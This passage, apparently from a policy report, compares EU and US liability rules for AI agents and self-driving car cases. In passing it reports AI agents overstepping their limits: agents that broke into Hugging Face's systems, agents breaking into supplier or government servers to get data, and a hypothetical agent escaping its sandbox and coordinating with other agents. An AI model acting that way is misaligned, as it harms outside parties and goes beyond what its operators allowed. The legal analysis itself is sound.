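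Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect. People who are used to unreliable software may be entitled to expect safer software than they usually get. Few people have settled expectations about agents yet, and advertising will probably shape them, because courts consider how a manufacturer presents its product. A company that advertises an agent as able to run a house alone creates higher expectations than one that sells it as an adviser. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* describes a continuing debate over whether to define defects by average performance, inherent risk or user control.

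It is probably most sensible to treat the other two comparisons as evidence of what the public can expect. People can expect an agent not to do something that any competent adult would recognise as dangerous and that a simple check would have stopped, though they can't expect it never to choose badly. By that standard, the heating agent is defective, and so is a research agent that breaks into a government website to get statistics. An agent that pays a convincing forged invoice may not be defective if its developer offered a spending limit and the deployer turned it off.

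### Garcia v. Character.AI

In the leading American case so far, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies after her fourteen-year-old son, who had been using its Character.AI app, died by suicide in 2024. The app lets people talk to chatbots that play fictional characters. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed her product liability claims to continue. According to UIC Law Library, the judge treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, such as failing to check users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in it.

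In January 2026 Garcia agreed to settle with Character Technologies and Google, which she had also sued. No jury decided whether the app was defective, and the 2025 ruling doesn't bind other courts.

The judge's distinction should help people harmed by agents, because deleting a file or turning off a boiler is hard to describe as expressing an idea. They still have to prove a design defect, which in many states means finding an expert to describe a safer alternative. The AI LEAD Act, a bill in the US Senate, would classify AI systems as products nationwide.

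### Who can claim, and for what

Only natural persons have a right to compensation under the European directive, although an insurer that has paid a victim can take over the claim. The directive covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the loss of private data. Januschewsky notes that it removes the old €500 deductible for property damage, which makes small claims more worthwhile.

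The table applies these rules to some of the earlier cases and a few invented ones, as if each had happened in the EU under the new rules and involved a defective agent or software.

| Loss | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Furniture in the neighbour's flat | Yes | Damage to private property |
| Family photos that an agent deletes | Yes, unless the family can restore them free | Loss of private data |
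| A freelancer's ruined laptop, used for work and at home | Yes | The exclusion covers only property used exclusively for work |
| Client files on that laptop | No | Data used for work, even partly |
| Hugging Face's costs after the intrusion | No | The victim is a company |
| The extra air fare Jake Moffatt paid | No | Purely financial loss |
| Derek Mobley's job rejections | No | Discrimination |
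| Medical records that an agent leaks | No | Breach of privacy |

The directive leaves other legal claims intact, so some of these victims might still recover under data protection law, discrimination law or national negligence rules. French courts, for instance, are more willing than English ones to compensate purely financial loss. But these victims would have to prove their claims without the directive's help, unless another law provides something similar.

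According to its recitals, the directive excludes work data to avoid the risk of too many lawsuits, and business property because it aims to compensate only natural persons. The usual argument for leaving out businesses is that they can bargain with suppliers and buy insurance. That is reasonable for a company that chose to use an agent, even if small customers have little bargaining power. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) contrasts the directive with JPMorgan's position, which leaves losses from an AI agent with the client. Hugging Face, however, had no chance to bargain because it had no agreement with OpenAI about the agents that attacked it.

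### How far the member states have got

Each member state has to write the directive into national law before it applies there. A late-summer 2026 survey by the law firm Reed Smith, *EU Product Liability Directive*, found that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so. Twelve other countries had draft legislation, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress.

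Germany has since written the directive into national law. According to Januschewsky, its parliament passed the law on 8 October and the government published it on 27 October. Austria's justice ministry sent out a draft for consultation, which closed on 12 November, but as of 4 December the government had not yet put a bill before parliament.

If a country misses the deadline for putting the directive into national law, victims there generally can't rely on the directive against a private company. National courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but this may not help much if that law excludes software. A victim could also try to sue the state for the delay.

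National laws will differ somewhat. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025) found that Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and several others were keeping the development-risk defence, while Finland's draft left it out. Reed Smith adds that Finland and Sweden proposed a lower threshold for the presumption about complex cases, which may conflict with the directive.

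The new rules apply only to products that go on the market or into service after 8 December 2026. An agent released in November 2026 therefore falls under the old directive at first. But a substantial update counts as a new release, and developers update agents so often that the agent may soon come under the new rules.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The European Commission had also planned a law for claims based on fault, the AI Liability Directive, which it proposed in 2022 alongside the new product rules. The directive would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's output. Businesses as well as consumers could have used it, including against deployers. But national law would still have decided which losses count, so the directive would not have created a claim for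 purely financial loss where none existed.

The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. When the European Parliament debated AI on 22 October 2026, Socialists and Greens called for reviving it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted a liability act that also covered testing and development. She compared AI to a phone charger that explodes, where the manufacturer has to pay for the damage. After the Hugging Face intrusion, Sam Altman had suggested a similar idea for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

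Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gave Europe a full rulebook. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) reports her concern that European developers were falling behind American and Chinese competitors. Commission representative Jozef Síkela said that the Commission had supported the directive but that national governments were reluctant and no agreement was in sight. He also pointed to the AI Act and the new product rules, which cover some aspects of liability. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, had argued the week before that the AI Act was enough to deal with autonomous agents.

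The AI Act doesn't resolve the question of compensation. Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate it, told Tech Policy Press that its fines can punish a company without paying the victim. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI governance, says that neither the public nor European businesses are fully protected when AI companies' experiments cause harm.

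The opponents have a stronger case against the old proposal itself. Reviving it unchanged would help victims prove fault, but it would not help someone harmed by a developer that had taken every reasonable precaution. Van Sparrentak's idea of covering tests better addresses what went wrong in 2026, though a new act would also have to cover business losses to help a victim like Hugging Face.

### What the directive rewards

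The rules on evidence give developers a reason to keep good records, because a developer that can't show what its agent did will find it hard to rebut a presumption. But a court can order a company to disclose only evidence it has, so a developer that never recorded its agent's actions hasn't refused to disclose anything. The directive partly addresses this by presuming a defect when a product lacks logging that the law requires. Where no law requires logs, developers may still have a reason to keep few records. Reed Smith also warns that many member states don't protect communications with in-house lawyers from disclosure, which could discourage staff from putting their concerns in writing.

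The directive's rules on updates are better designed. A developer that remains liable after release has a reason to keep looking for faults. It also has less to fear from fixing them, since a court can't find the earlier version defective solely because the developer released an update. English negligence law, by contrast, may discourage safety updates.

One risk is that a developer could shorten the time it is responsible for a model by giving up control of it. If the developer sells the model for customers to run themselves and keeps no way to update it, it may avoid liability for faults that arise later, but it also can't repair them.

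The directive also does not require manufacturers to carry insurance, so a start-up with few assets may still take too little care, though its victims can claim compensation from the model developer if the model was defective.

The excluded losses weaken the incentive to fix faults, even for developers that can pay. Suppose a fault in a popular agent causes €10 million of harm a year in Europe, of which €1 million is damage to homes and family files and €9 million is lost business and stolen money. The developer could fix it for €3 million. If it had to pay for all the harm, it would fix the fault within the year. Under the directive alone, the repair would save it only €1 million a year and take three years to pay for itself, and the agent may not stay on the market that long. Other claims could strengthen the incentive, but many would still require victims to prove carelessness.

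## American proposals to make developers liable, from recklessness to strict liability

The United States has no equivalent of the European directive, and the Trump administration prefers lawsuits under existing law to new rules for AI. Several members of Congress think existing law is too weak and have proposed bills that would make developers pay for harm their agents cause, in some cases even if the developer was careful.

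### Lawsuits instead of rules

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that safety depends on AI's creators being "liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, argues that existing liability law works better than new rules. President Trump wants the Justice Department to intervene if models get out of hand (Eastland, 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*).

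A reasonable argument for preferring lawsuits to regulation is that a regulator has to decide in advance which precautions every company must take, whereas a company that expects to pay for accidents can look for the cheapest way to prevent them. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) argues that liability also gives companies a financial reason to find risks before a release. But this works only if courts make companies pay, and at present they often can't. The hacking statute requires intent, and negligence law generally excludes purely financial loss. Stanciuc also reports a warning from Gabriel Weil, the law professor who identified the gap in negligence law, that an agent might do something that would be a crime if a human did it, without anyone being held responsible. People who prefer lawsuits to regulation therefore have a good reason to support a bill that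 would let those lawsuits succeed.

The administration has since gone beyond lawsuits. On 9 October its new Super Intelligence Force told companies to disclose incidents immediately and remedy the harm, but didn't specify what would happen if they failed to. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the force has also given developers of the most capable models until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Neither step gives victims a claim for compensation.

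Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, chaired a Senate hearing on rogue AI agents on 30 September. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, thought state tort law and the Federal Trade Commission could hold AI companies accountable to some extent, but still urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers. Hawley said the people who made an agent should be responsible if it crashes a hospital's emergency room or shuts down a bank. Two other Republicans, Rick Scott and Joni Ernst, were more worried about the United States falling behind China, while Democrats focused on mandatory safety standards.

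### What a claimant would have to prove

The table starts with the bill that would demand the most from someone suing a developer.

| Bill | Status in early December 2026 | What the claimant must prove against a developer |
|---|---|---|
| RISE Act | Before the Senate since June 2025 | Recklessness or wilful misconduct, if the developer made the required disclosures and a professional was using its product |
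| AI Agent Accountability Act | Before the Senate since about 1 October 2026 | The developer lacked reasonable safeguards against hacking, and knew or should have known that its agent could hack |
| AI LEAD Act | Before the Senate since September 2025 | A careless design or warning, a broken promise about the product, or an unreasonably dangerous defect |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft, December 2026 | The model took an unintended action against a third party |
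| CLAIM Act | Draft, October 2026 | The developer's AI caused the harm, however careful the developer was |

None of these proposals is law. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed by 3 January 2027, when its current term ends, will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

### Careless safeguards against hacking

Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, wrote the AI Agent Accountability Act to close the gap in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Before introducing it, Hawley described a bill against reckless design by companies and reckless deployment by users. The bill itself is stricter on developers because it essentially sets a negligence test. According to a Taiwanese news report, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a developer would be liable if it failed to put reasonable safeguards in place and knew or should have known that its agent could hack.

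The operator, roughly the deployer, would be liable only if it knew that its agent would "recklessly" cause damage or loss by hacking. The wording is awkward because an agent has no legal state of mind, so courts would probably ask whether the operator knew of a serious risk and went ahead anyway. The wholesaler would not be liable just for failing to realise that its invoice agent might break into a supplier's server. The same is true of the householder whose agents used a defence contractor's access point.

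Developers routinely test how well their models can hack, so they could rarely claim not to have known the risk. In a case like Hugging Face's, the dispute would therefore be about safeguards, such as the monitors OpenAI had left off.

The bill could also help victims recover financial losses, although its sponsors talk more about punishment. Under the existing Act, the losses a victim can claim include the cost of responding to an intrusion, assessing the damage and restoring systems. If the bill keeps this definition of loss, Hugging Face could recover most of what it would be unable to recover under negligence law.

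The bill's criminal penalties are harder to defend. Murphy said executives could go to prison, but American law rarely imprisons people over something they should have known but didn't. Prosecutors might seldom use the power, since they would have to prove the case beyond reasonable doubt. Even so, a civil claim would provide much of the same incentive with less risk of punishing an honest mistake.

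Someone could also remove the safeguards from a well-protected model. The developer would argue that the safeguards were reasonable when it released the model, and a court would have to decide whether a safeguard is reasonable if a customer can remove it in a few hours.

The bill covers only hacking, so it would not apply to the false tip to the Philadelphia police or to an agent that turns off a boiler in January.

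### Defective products

The AI LEAD Act would cover a much wider range of accidents. Hawley introduced it with Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, after three parents testified in the Senate about children harmed by chatbots. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*, Hawley asks why AI companies should be treated differently from the maker of a defective toy car, which an injured child's parents can sue. The bill would classify AI systems as products nationwide, and its definition includes systems that take actions, so it would cover agents too.

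Drug & Device Law Blog (2025) lists four ways to sue a developer: negligent design, negligent failure to warn, breach of an express warranty, and strict liability for a defective condition that makes the product unreasonably dangerous. It notes that there is no separate claim for manufacturing defects, but this matters little for software whose copies are all identical. Only the last claim is strict liability, and it still requires the claimant to prove a defect.

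Some of the bill's rules of proof would help claimants. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* explains that a court could infer a defect in some cases, and that the bill makes special provision for "manifestly unreasonable" designs. Developers would have a defence where a risk was open and obvious, and they might argue that everyone knows agents behave unexpectedly, so no warning was needed. That defence would be weak against a stranger, who never chose to use the agent and wouldn't have seen a warning.

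The most unusual provisions concern deployers. The Senate Judiciary Committee's section-by-section summary, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, says that a deployer counts as a developer if it substantially modifies the system or intentionally misuses it. Otherwise, a court must dismiss the deployer if the developer is taking part in the case and can pay. If the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the deployer is liable for everything the developer would have owed.

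This gives deployers a reason to care who they buy from. If the wholesaler chooses a start-up with few assets, it may end up paying for the start-up's defects and probably wouldn't recover much from the start-up. The rule does less to encourage deployers to run the agent carefully. A wholesaler that set no spending limit could leave the federal case as soon as a solvent developer joined it, so only state negligence law would give it a reason to set one.

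Foreign developers would have to appoint someone in the United States to receive lawsuits on their behalf before offering an AI system there. If a developer failed to do so, a business that ran its system could be liable in the developer's place.

The bill would also stop companies in the supply chain from using contracts to limit their responsibility unreasonably, which could invalidate some of the liability caps in AI companies' standard terms. Claimants would have four years to sue from when they discovered, or should have discovered, the harm and its cause. They could also sue over harm from before the law passed, which would compensate earlier victims but couldn't change how careful companies had been.

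The bill is less clear about whether a harmed business can sue. The section on developers covers harm to a "business or consumer", but the bill's list of who can sue includes only the attorney general, state attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals. A company like Hugging Face might have to persuade an attorney general to sue on its behalf.

The bill has influenced at least one other proposal. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) describes the Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft from March that would give developers and deployers a duty to prevent foreseeable harm. The draft, from the office of Sen. Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, reuses the AI LEAD Act's main section headings almost word for word, so Republican support for liability is wider than the September hearing suggested.

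### Liability despite reasonable care

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released her draft CLAIM Act in October. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Stanciuc adds that developers would be responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care. This would fill the gap Weil identified.

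Even under strict liability, someone has to trace the victim's harm to a particular developer's model, which was the main problem in the case of the householder and the seventeen copies of Claude. Congress would also have to decide which losses count. If it excluded purely financial loss, as the European directive does, strict liability would do little for the victims of the 2026 intrusions.

The SAFE AI Act (Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence) is mainly a safety proposal. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes safety requirements, incident reporting, civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models. Hashim and colleagues report that the discussion draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

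Much depends on whose intention counts. If a thief tells an agent to break into a bank, the thief intended the break-in, and the developer would have a good argument that the clause doesn't apply. If the wholesaler asks for a supplier's price list and the agent breaks into the supplier's server to get it, nobody intended the break-in, so the developer would pay. The result resembles the English taskforce's distinction between misuse and autonomous acts, except that the victim needn't show anyone was careless. Some cases will be harder, such as when a deployer tells its agent to get the price list "whatever it takes".

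The word "unintended" might also encourage developers to use human approval to avoid liability. An action that a deployer's employee has approved is hard to call unintended, so a developer could build an agent that constantly asks for approval and leave the deployer responsible for any harm. Congress could prevent this by specifying that approval counts only if the person had enough time and information to refuse.

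Because the clause protects third parties, the wholesaler could not use it to recover its own money from a mistaken payment. That seems fair, since the wholesaler chose the agent and can set limits on it. A strict rule also has to cover modified models. The AI LEAD Act would treat anyone who substantially modifies a system as its developer, and that approach would work reasonably well here too, although it is hard to say when a long set of instructions becomes a modification.

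Celeste Maloy of Utah is the only Republican among the SAFE AI Act's three sponsors. The draft would let states pass stronger laws. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

### Immunity in return for disclosure

The RISE Act, proposed by Cynthia Lummis, a Republican senator from Wyoming, would instead protect developers from civil claims when "learned professionals", such as doctors and lawyers, use their products to serve clients. Under the bill, *S. 2081* (2025), the developer would have to publish a model card describing the system's training data, tests and limitations, along with its model specification, which generally sets out how the developer wants the model to behave. The developer could withhold only trade secrets unrelated to safety, and would have to explain in writing why it withheld them. It would also have to tell professionals about known ways the product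 fails.

The developer would have 30 days to update these documents after releasing a new version or discovering a serious new kind of failure. If it missed the deadline, it would lose its immunity only for later harm that the missing update caused. The immunity would never cover recklessness or wilful misconduct. It would override state-law claims, except those based on fraud, knowing misrepresentation or use outside professional work.

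This is a sensible bargain if the professional checks the work. A doctor who knows that a system often misreads children's doses can check those doses carefully. But a clinic might use an agent to renew prescriptions so that no doctor has to read each one. If the agent ordered ten times the right dose, the patient could sue only the clinic, even if the developer could have fixed the fault cheaply. The bill also doesn't clearly limit the immunity to claims by clients, so a stranger harmed by a lawyer's agent might also be unable to sue the developer.

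The bill would encourage developers to publish what they know, something liability rules do badly. It would do less to make them look for faults, because the 30 days start only when the developer discovers one. Congress could also require the same documents without offering immunity, as California already does to some extent for the most capable models.

### The case for strict liability

Developers know far more about their models than anyone who might sue them. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which has written model bills for state legislatures, argues that victims can't prove what only the developer knows. Strict liability makes most of that evidence unnecessary, because the victim no longer has to show what the engineers knew or what another company would have done.

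Strict liability also spares courts from judging precautions that experts disagree about. A jury can understand that an agent should have had a spending limit, but it would find it much harder to decide whether a developer should have held back a model for another month of testing, especially if no other company has ever run the test. Under strict liability, the developer makes that decision and pays for the harm if the decision is wrong.

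The best economic argument for strict liability is that it can give developers a financial reason to invent new safeguards as well as use existing ones. Suppose an agent causes $50 million of harm a year despite all known safeguards, and its developer could spend $10 million on research that has an even chance of halving the harm. Under negligence, a careful developer owes nothing for that harm, so the research would save it no damages. Under strict liability, the developer owes damages for all of it, so the research would save an average of $12.5 million in the first year alone.

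American courts apply strict liability to a few "abnormally dangerous" activities, such as blasting with explosives. They generally ask whether the activity is uncommon and leaves a high risk of physical harm even when everyone takes care. Few companies train frontier models, but judges would disagree about the size of the risk. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute would settle this by declaring that developing, training and releasing a frontier model is abnormally dangerous. The bill would also rule out any defence that the model acted autonomously and, according to the institute's summary, void contracts that make others indemnify the developer.

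That bill imposes strict liability only for catastrophic harm, which is an odd limit. It wouldn't cover the modest damage of 2026, and a developer that caused a catastrophe probably couldn't pay for it.

Some lawyers would rather reform negligence law. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan proposes that courts recognise a duty of care for economic and emotional injury when a model behaves much as a serious human wrongdoer would. He would also have courts borrow product liability's "malfunction doctrine", which lets a jury infer a defect from how a product failed. These changes would help Hugging Face considerably, since a break-in would be serious wrongdoing if a person did it, and they wouldn't require Congress to act. But courts might take years to agree on them, and if a developer could still escape liability by proving it had been careful, victims would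 bear the remaining risk.

### Charging for near misses

Even strict liability still deters too little when the possible harm far exceeds what the developer could pay, which is known as the judgment-proof problem. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion plans to release a model that has a one in 10,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe. The expected loss is $1 billion. But the developer can't lose more than $50 billion, so its own expected payment is only $5 million, and it has no financial reason to spend more than that on removing the risk.

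In a 2024 article, Weil proposes that courts collect the difference earlier, by awarding punitive damages (damages beyond the victim's compensation) after smaller accidents that revealed the same danger. If there is a 10% chance that the model's weakness will first show up in a minor incident, punitive damages of $10 billion then would make the developer's expected payment $1 billion. The developer can afford $10 billion, so it has a reason to take the catastrophe into account before releasing the model.

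Under Weil's proposal, the size of the award would depend on how much the precautions that could have prevented the accident would also have reduced the risk of catastrophe. A court would learn very little about that risk from an agent that orders 10,000 umbrellas instead of 1,000. If an agent escaped its sandbox, attacked another company and coordinated with other agents, the court would learn much more, even if the repairs cost only $1 million.

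The award depends on the chance of catastrophe, which is hard to estimate. In this example, the right award would be $100 million if the chance were one in a million and $100 billion, twice what the developer owns, if it were one in 1,000. Expert estimates of the chance differ by at least a factor of 1,000. Weil could fairly reply that existing law makes developers pay almost nothing for this risk, which is almost certainly too little, but a jury would find it hard to do much better than guess.

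Weil's proposal would also require a change in American law. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and Weil would drop this requirement. A statute could do that, but it couldn't override the constitutional limits set by the Supreme Court. The Court has held that few awards above nine times the ordinary damages will be constitutional, and that a jury can't punish a defendant directly for harm to people outside the case. An award of $10 billion on top of $1 million in ordinary damages would be 10,000 times the ordinary damages.

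The proposal might also discourage disclosure. Anthropic might have searched its own records less eagerly if each intrusion it found could cost it billions. Courts could reduce the award against companies that report quickly and increase it against those that hide an incident. A proposal like Weil's would probably need both adjustments, because otherwise the developers with the most alarming near misses would have the most to gain from hiding them.

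### Control, open models and careless victims

Developers' objection that they can't control what customers do with their models doesn't excuse how a model behaves on its own. The Future of Life Institute points out that frontier developers alone control the design, training data, testing and safety mechanisms, while the smaller companies that take on the liability by contract can do little to test or fix the model. A developer can also charge more for risky uses, or refuse them.

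Sometimes the developer and the deployer are both at fault. A hospital might give an agent far too much access, and the model might then get around the one remaining restriction. Under the AI LEAD Act, the two could be jointly liable if each contributed in ways the bill covers. The victim could then collect the full damages from either one, and the two would have to divide the liability between themselves.

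The objection about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, is more serious. According to 葉, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, have urged policymakers not to ban such models, arguing that they strengthen defences and increase transparency. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks they are more likely to do the opposite. Strict liability could have a similar effect to a ban for a developer that earns nothing from a download and can't monitor or recall the model afterwards.

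Supporters can reply that whoever removes a model's safeguards should answer for the result, and that a model that does more harm than good should disappear. Both points are right, but they don't fully answer the objection. If anyone can easily remove the safeguards, the developer could have foreseen that somebody would. And many of an open model's benefits go to people who never pay the developer, so strict liability would discourage some releases that are worthwhile overall. Congress would probably have to choose between losing some open models and leaving some of their victims uncompensated.

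Carelessness by victims is easier to deal with, because courts can reduce their compensation. If a company leaves an administrator's password on a public webpage and an agent uses it to do $1 million of damage, a court that put 30% of the fault on the company could award it $700,000. Most American states already make reductions like this in strict product liability cases. Companies would also keep protecting their systems because human hackers seldom pay compensation.

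### Does liability stop innovation?

Opponents of strict liability also warn that it would keep useful products off the market. The most relevant evidence comes from medical implants. In *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022), the economists Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo studied what happened after patients began suing the companies that supplied implant materials.

In the 1980s a small company called Vitek sold jaw implants coated with a material that contained Teflon. Many failed, and Vitek went bankrupt in 1990. Patients then sued DuPont, which had made the Teflon. Each implant contained only a few cents' worth, but DuPont spent years and tens of millions of dollars on the lawsuits, even though it generally won. Lawsuits over silicone breast implants alarmed other suppliers around the same time. Several large chemical companies stopped selling materials for permanent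 implants or restricted their sales.

To estimate the effect of the lawsuits, Galasso and Luo compared American patents for implants with patents for other medical devices, before and after 1990. After 1990, implant patenting fell by 36% relative to the other devices. They found no significant fall in patents for the materials, probably because implants were a tiny part of the suppliers' business. The suppliers could leave the implant market, which hurt the implant makers.

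This is good evidence that a supplier's liability can reduce innovation further down the chain, but it doesn't show that AI would suffer a similar fall. DuPont made almost nothing from implants, so leaving the market cost it very little. OpenAI and Anthropic earn much of their money from models that customers use in agents, so they would probably raise prices or tighten safeguards before giving up the business. DuPont also had no part in designing the implants, whereas a model's developer has a large influence on what an agent does. Finally, a patent count doesn't measure whether the missing implants would have been any good.

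The comparison with DuPont fits some other companies in the chain better. A free mapping service that an agent consults, or a developer that gives its model away, similarly has little to gain from the risky use and a lot to lose. A large developer might also withdraw from particular markets, such as small hospitals, if they brought in little money and a lot of risk.

Other studies have found that liability can encourage innovation. In a 1993 study of American manufacturers, Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore found that low and moderate liability costs were associated with more new products, and only very high costs with fewer. In 2017, Galasso and Luo found that medical device patenting fell in states that limited the liability of doctors and hospitals, probably because doctors who face fewer lawsuits have less reason to buy safer equipment. Similarly, deployers that expect to pay for accidents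 should want to buy safer agents.

Some senators' worry about China applies more to sales abroad than to sales in the United States, where a foreign developer would face the same claims as an American one. Making the foreign developer pay would be difficult, so the AI LEAD Act would make the deployer liable in its place.

DuPont's experience also suggests that an uncertain rule can drive suppliers away even if they rarely lose in court. Congress responded in 1998 by protecting companies that supply only raw materials or parts for implants, if they meet the agreed specifications. A strict liability law for AI could include a similar exemption for the mapping service and other suppliers of general-purpose components, while leaving the model's developer liable for how the model behaves.

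## Self-driving cars in the United States: from the safety driver to the fleet operator

Most proposed liability rules for AI agents are untested, but American courts and regulators have dealt with self-driving car accidents since 2018. The early test cars had an employee behind the wheel to watch the computer, while companies such as Waymo now run taxis with nobody in the driver's seat. As companies removed the safety driver, responsibility moved towards the company. State permits seem to have changed companies' behaviour faster than lawsuits have.

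### Uber's safety driver

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its automated driving system killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency, but she was streaming a television show on her phone.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency, investigates accidents without deciding who is liable. Its *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reports that Uber's system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The system classified her first as a vehicle and later as an unknown object and a cyclist, and it never correctly predicted her path. With 1.2 seconds left, it determined that a collision was imminent. But Uber had designed it not to brake hard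 if braking could only soften a crash, and relied on Vasquez to intervene. She looked up about a second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking during tests. It had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. A camera filmed the remaining operator, but the company rarely checked the footage.

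The board named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It said contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision, Arizona's weak oversight of testing, and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe* (2019) quotes the board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, who called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by Uber.

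Only the safety driver, Vasquez, faced criminal charges. In 2019 an Arizona county attorney found no basis for charging Uber. A grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years' probation.

### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that a human in an automated system can absorb the blame for a failure despite having had little control over what the system did. She calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside, but here the technology is protected at the expense of the nearest operator. One of her main examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the confused pilots had a few minutes to work out what was wrong.

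The idea only partly fits Vasquez. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, so she had more control than the term suggests. But the board also called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. Visual Expert, a website critical of the board's report, calls it surprising that the board still named only the driver in its probable cause. Only Uber could have changed the design, which relied on one person staying alert for hours.

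An overworked employee who approves an AI agent's actions could end up in the same position as the safety driver. The company's records would show who approved a bad request, but probably not that the company set the workload.

Civil law is harder on companies, because they are vicariously liable for their employees' carelessness. FreightWaves' *Uber's "inadequate safety culture" contributed to fatal crash* reports that Uber settled with Herzberg's family shortly afterwards. Vasquez's distraction would have strengthened a claim against Uber, since the family could have relied on her carelessness without proving anything about the software. If a company removes the driver, the victim loses this route and has to prove fault in the software or in the company's own decisions.

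### Benavides v. Tesla

Tesla sold its driver-assistance system, Autopilot, to ordinary motorists, who had to keep watching the road while it steered. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was using it in his Model S in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck a couple standing beside it. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

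McGee admitted he should have been watching. He had also pressed the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's 45 mph limit for that road. But the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) describes several things Tesla could have done differently. The owner's manual said the steering feature was only for highways and limited-access roads, yet Tesla let drivers use it on this two-lane country road. The car detected the stop sign, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but didn't sound an alert or use its emergency brakes.

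Autopilot had also locked McGee out for inattention 23 times in three months. He would often pull over, shift into park and back into drive, and resume using Autopilot. Tesla recorded this misuse but didn't significantly restrict him.

Angulo and Benavides's family argued that Autopilot had a defective design and inadequate warnings. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla, says they argued that the car should have limited where Autopilot would work, used a camera to check that the driver was paying attention, and braked automatically for obstacles outside the lane. Judge Beth Bloom dismissed claims about faulty manufacture and negligent misrepresentation, but let a jury hear the rest. According to Stempel's *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash* (2025), she reasoned that McGee's carelessness didn't automatically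 make him solely responsible, particularly as he had expected Autopilot to avoid the collision.

In August 2025 the jury valued the harm at about $129 million and put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla. Florida generally makes each party pay only its own share, so Tesla owed about $43 million. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that $19.5 million of this was for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million was for Angulo. The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs and was not a defendant.

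The victims were bystanders, which mattered because in most states a driver who was 67% at fault would recover nothing, according to Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). The article adds that most people killed in Autopilot crashes have been the drivers themselves. Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* reports that Tesla won the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, in which the driver had been drinking.

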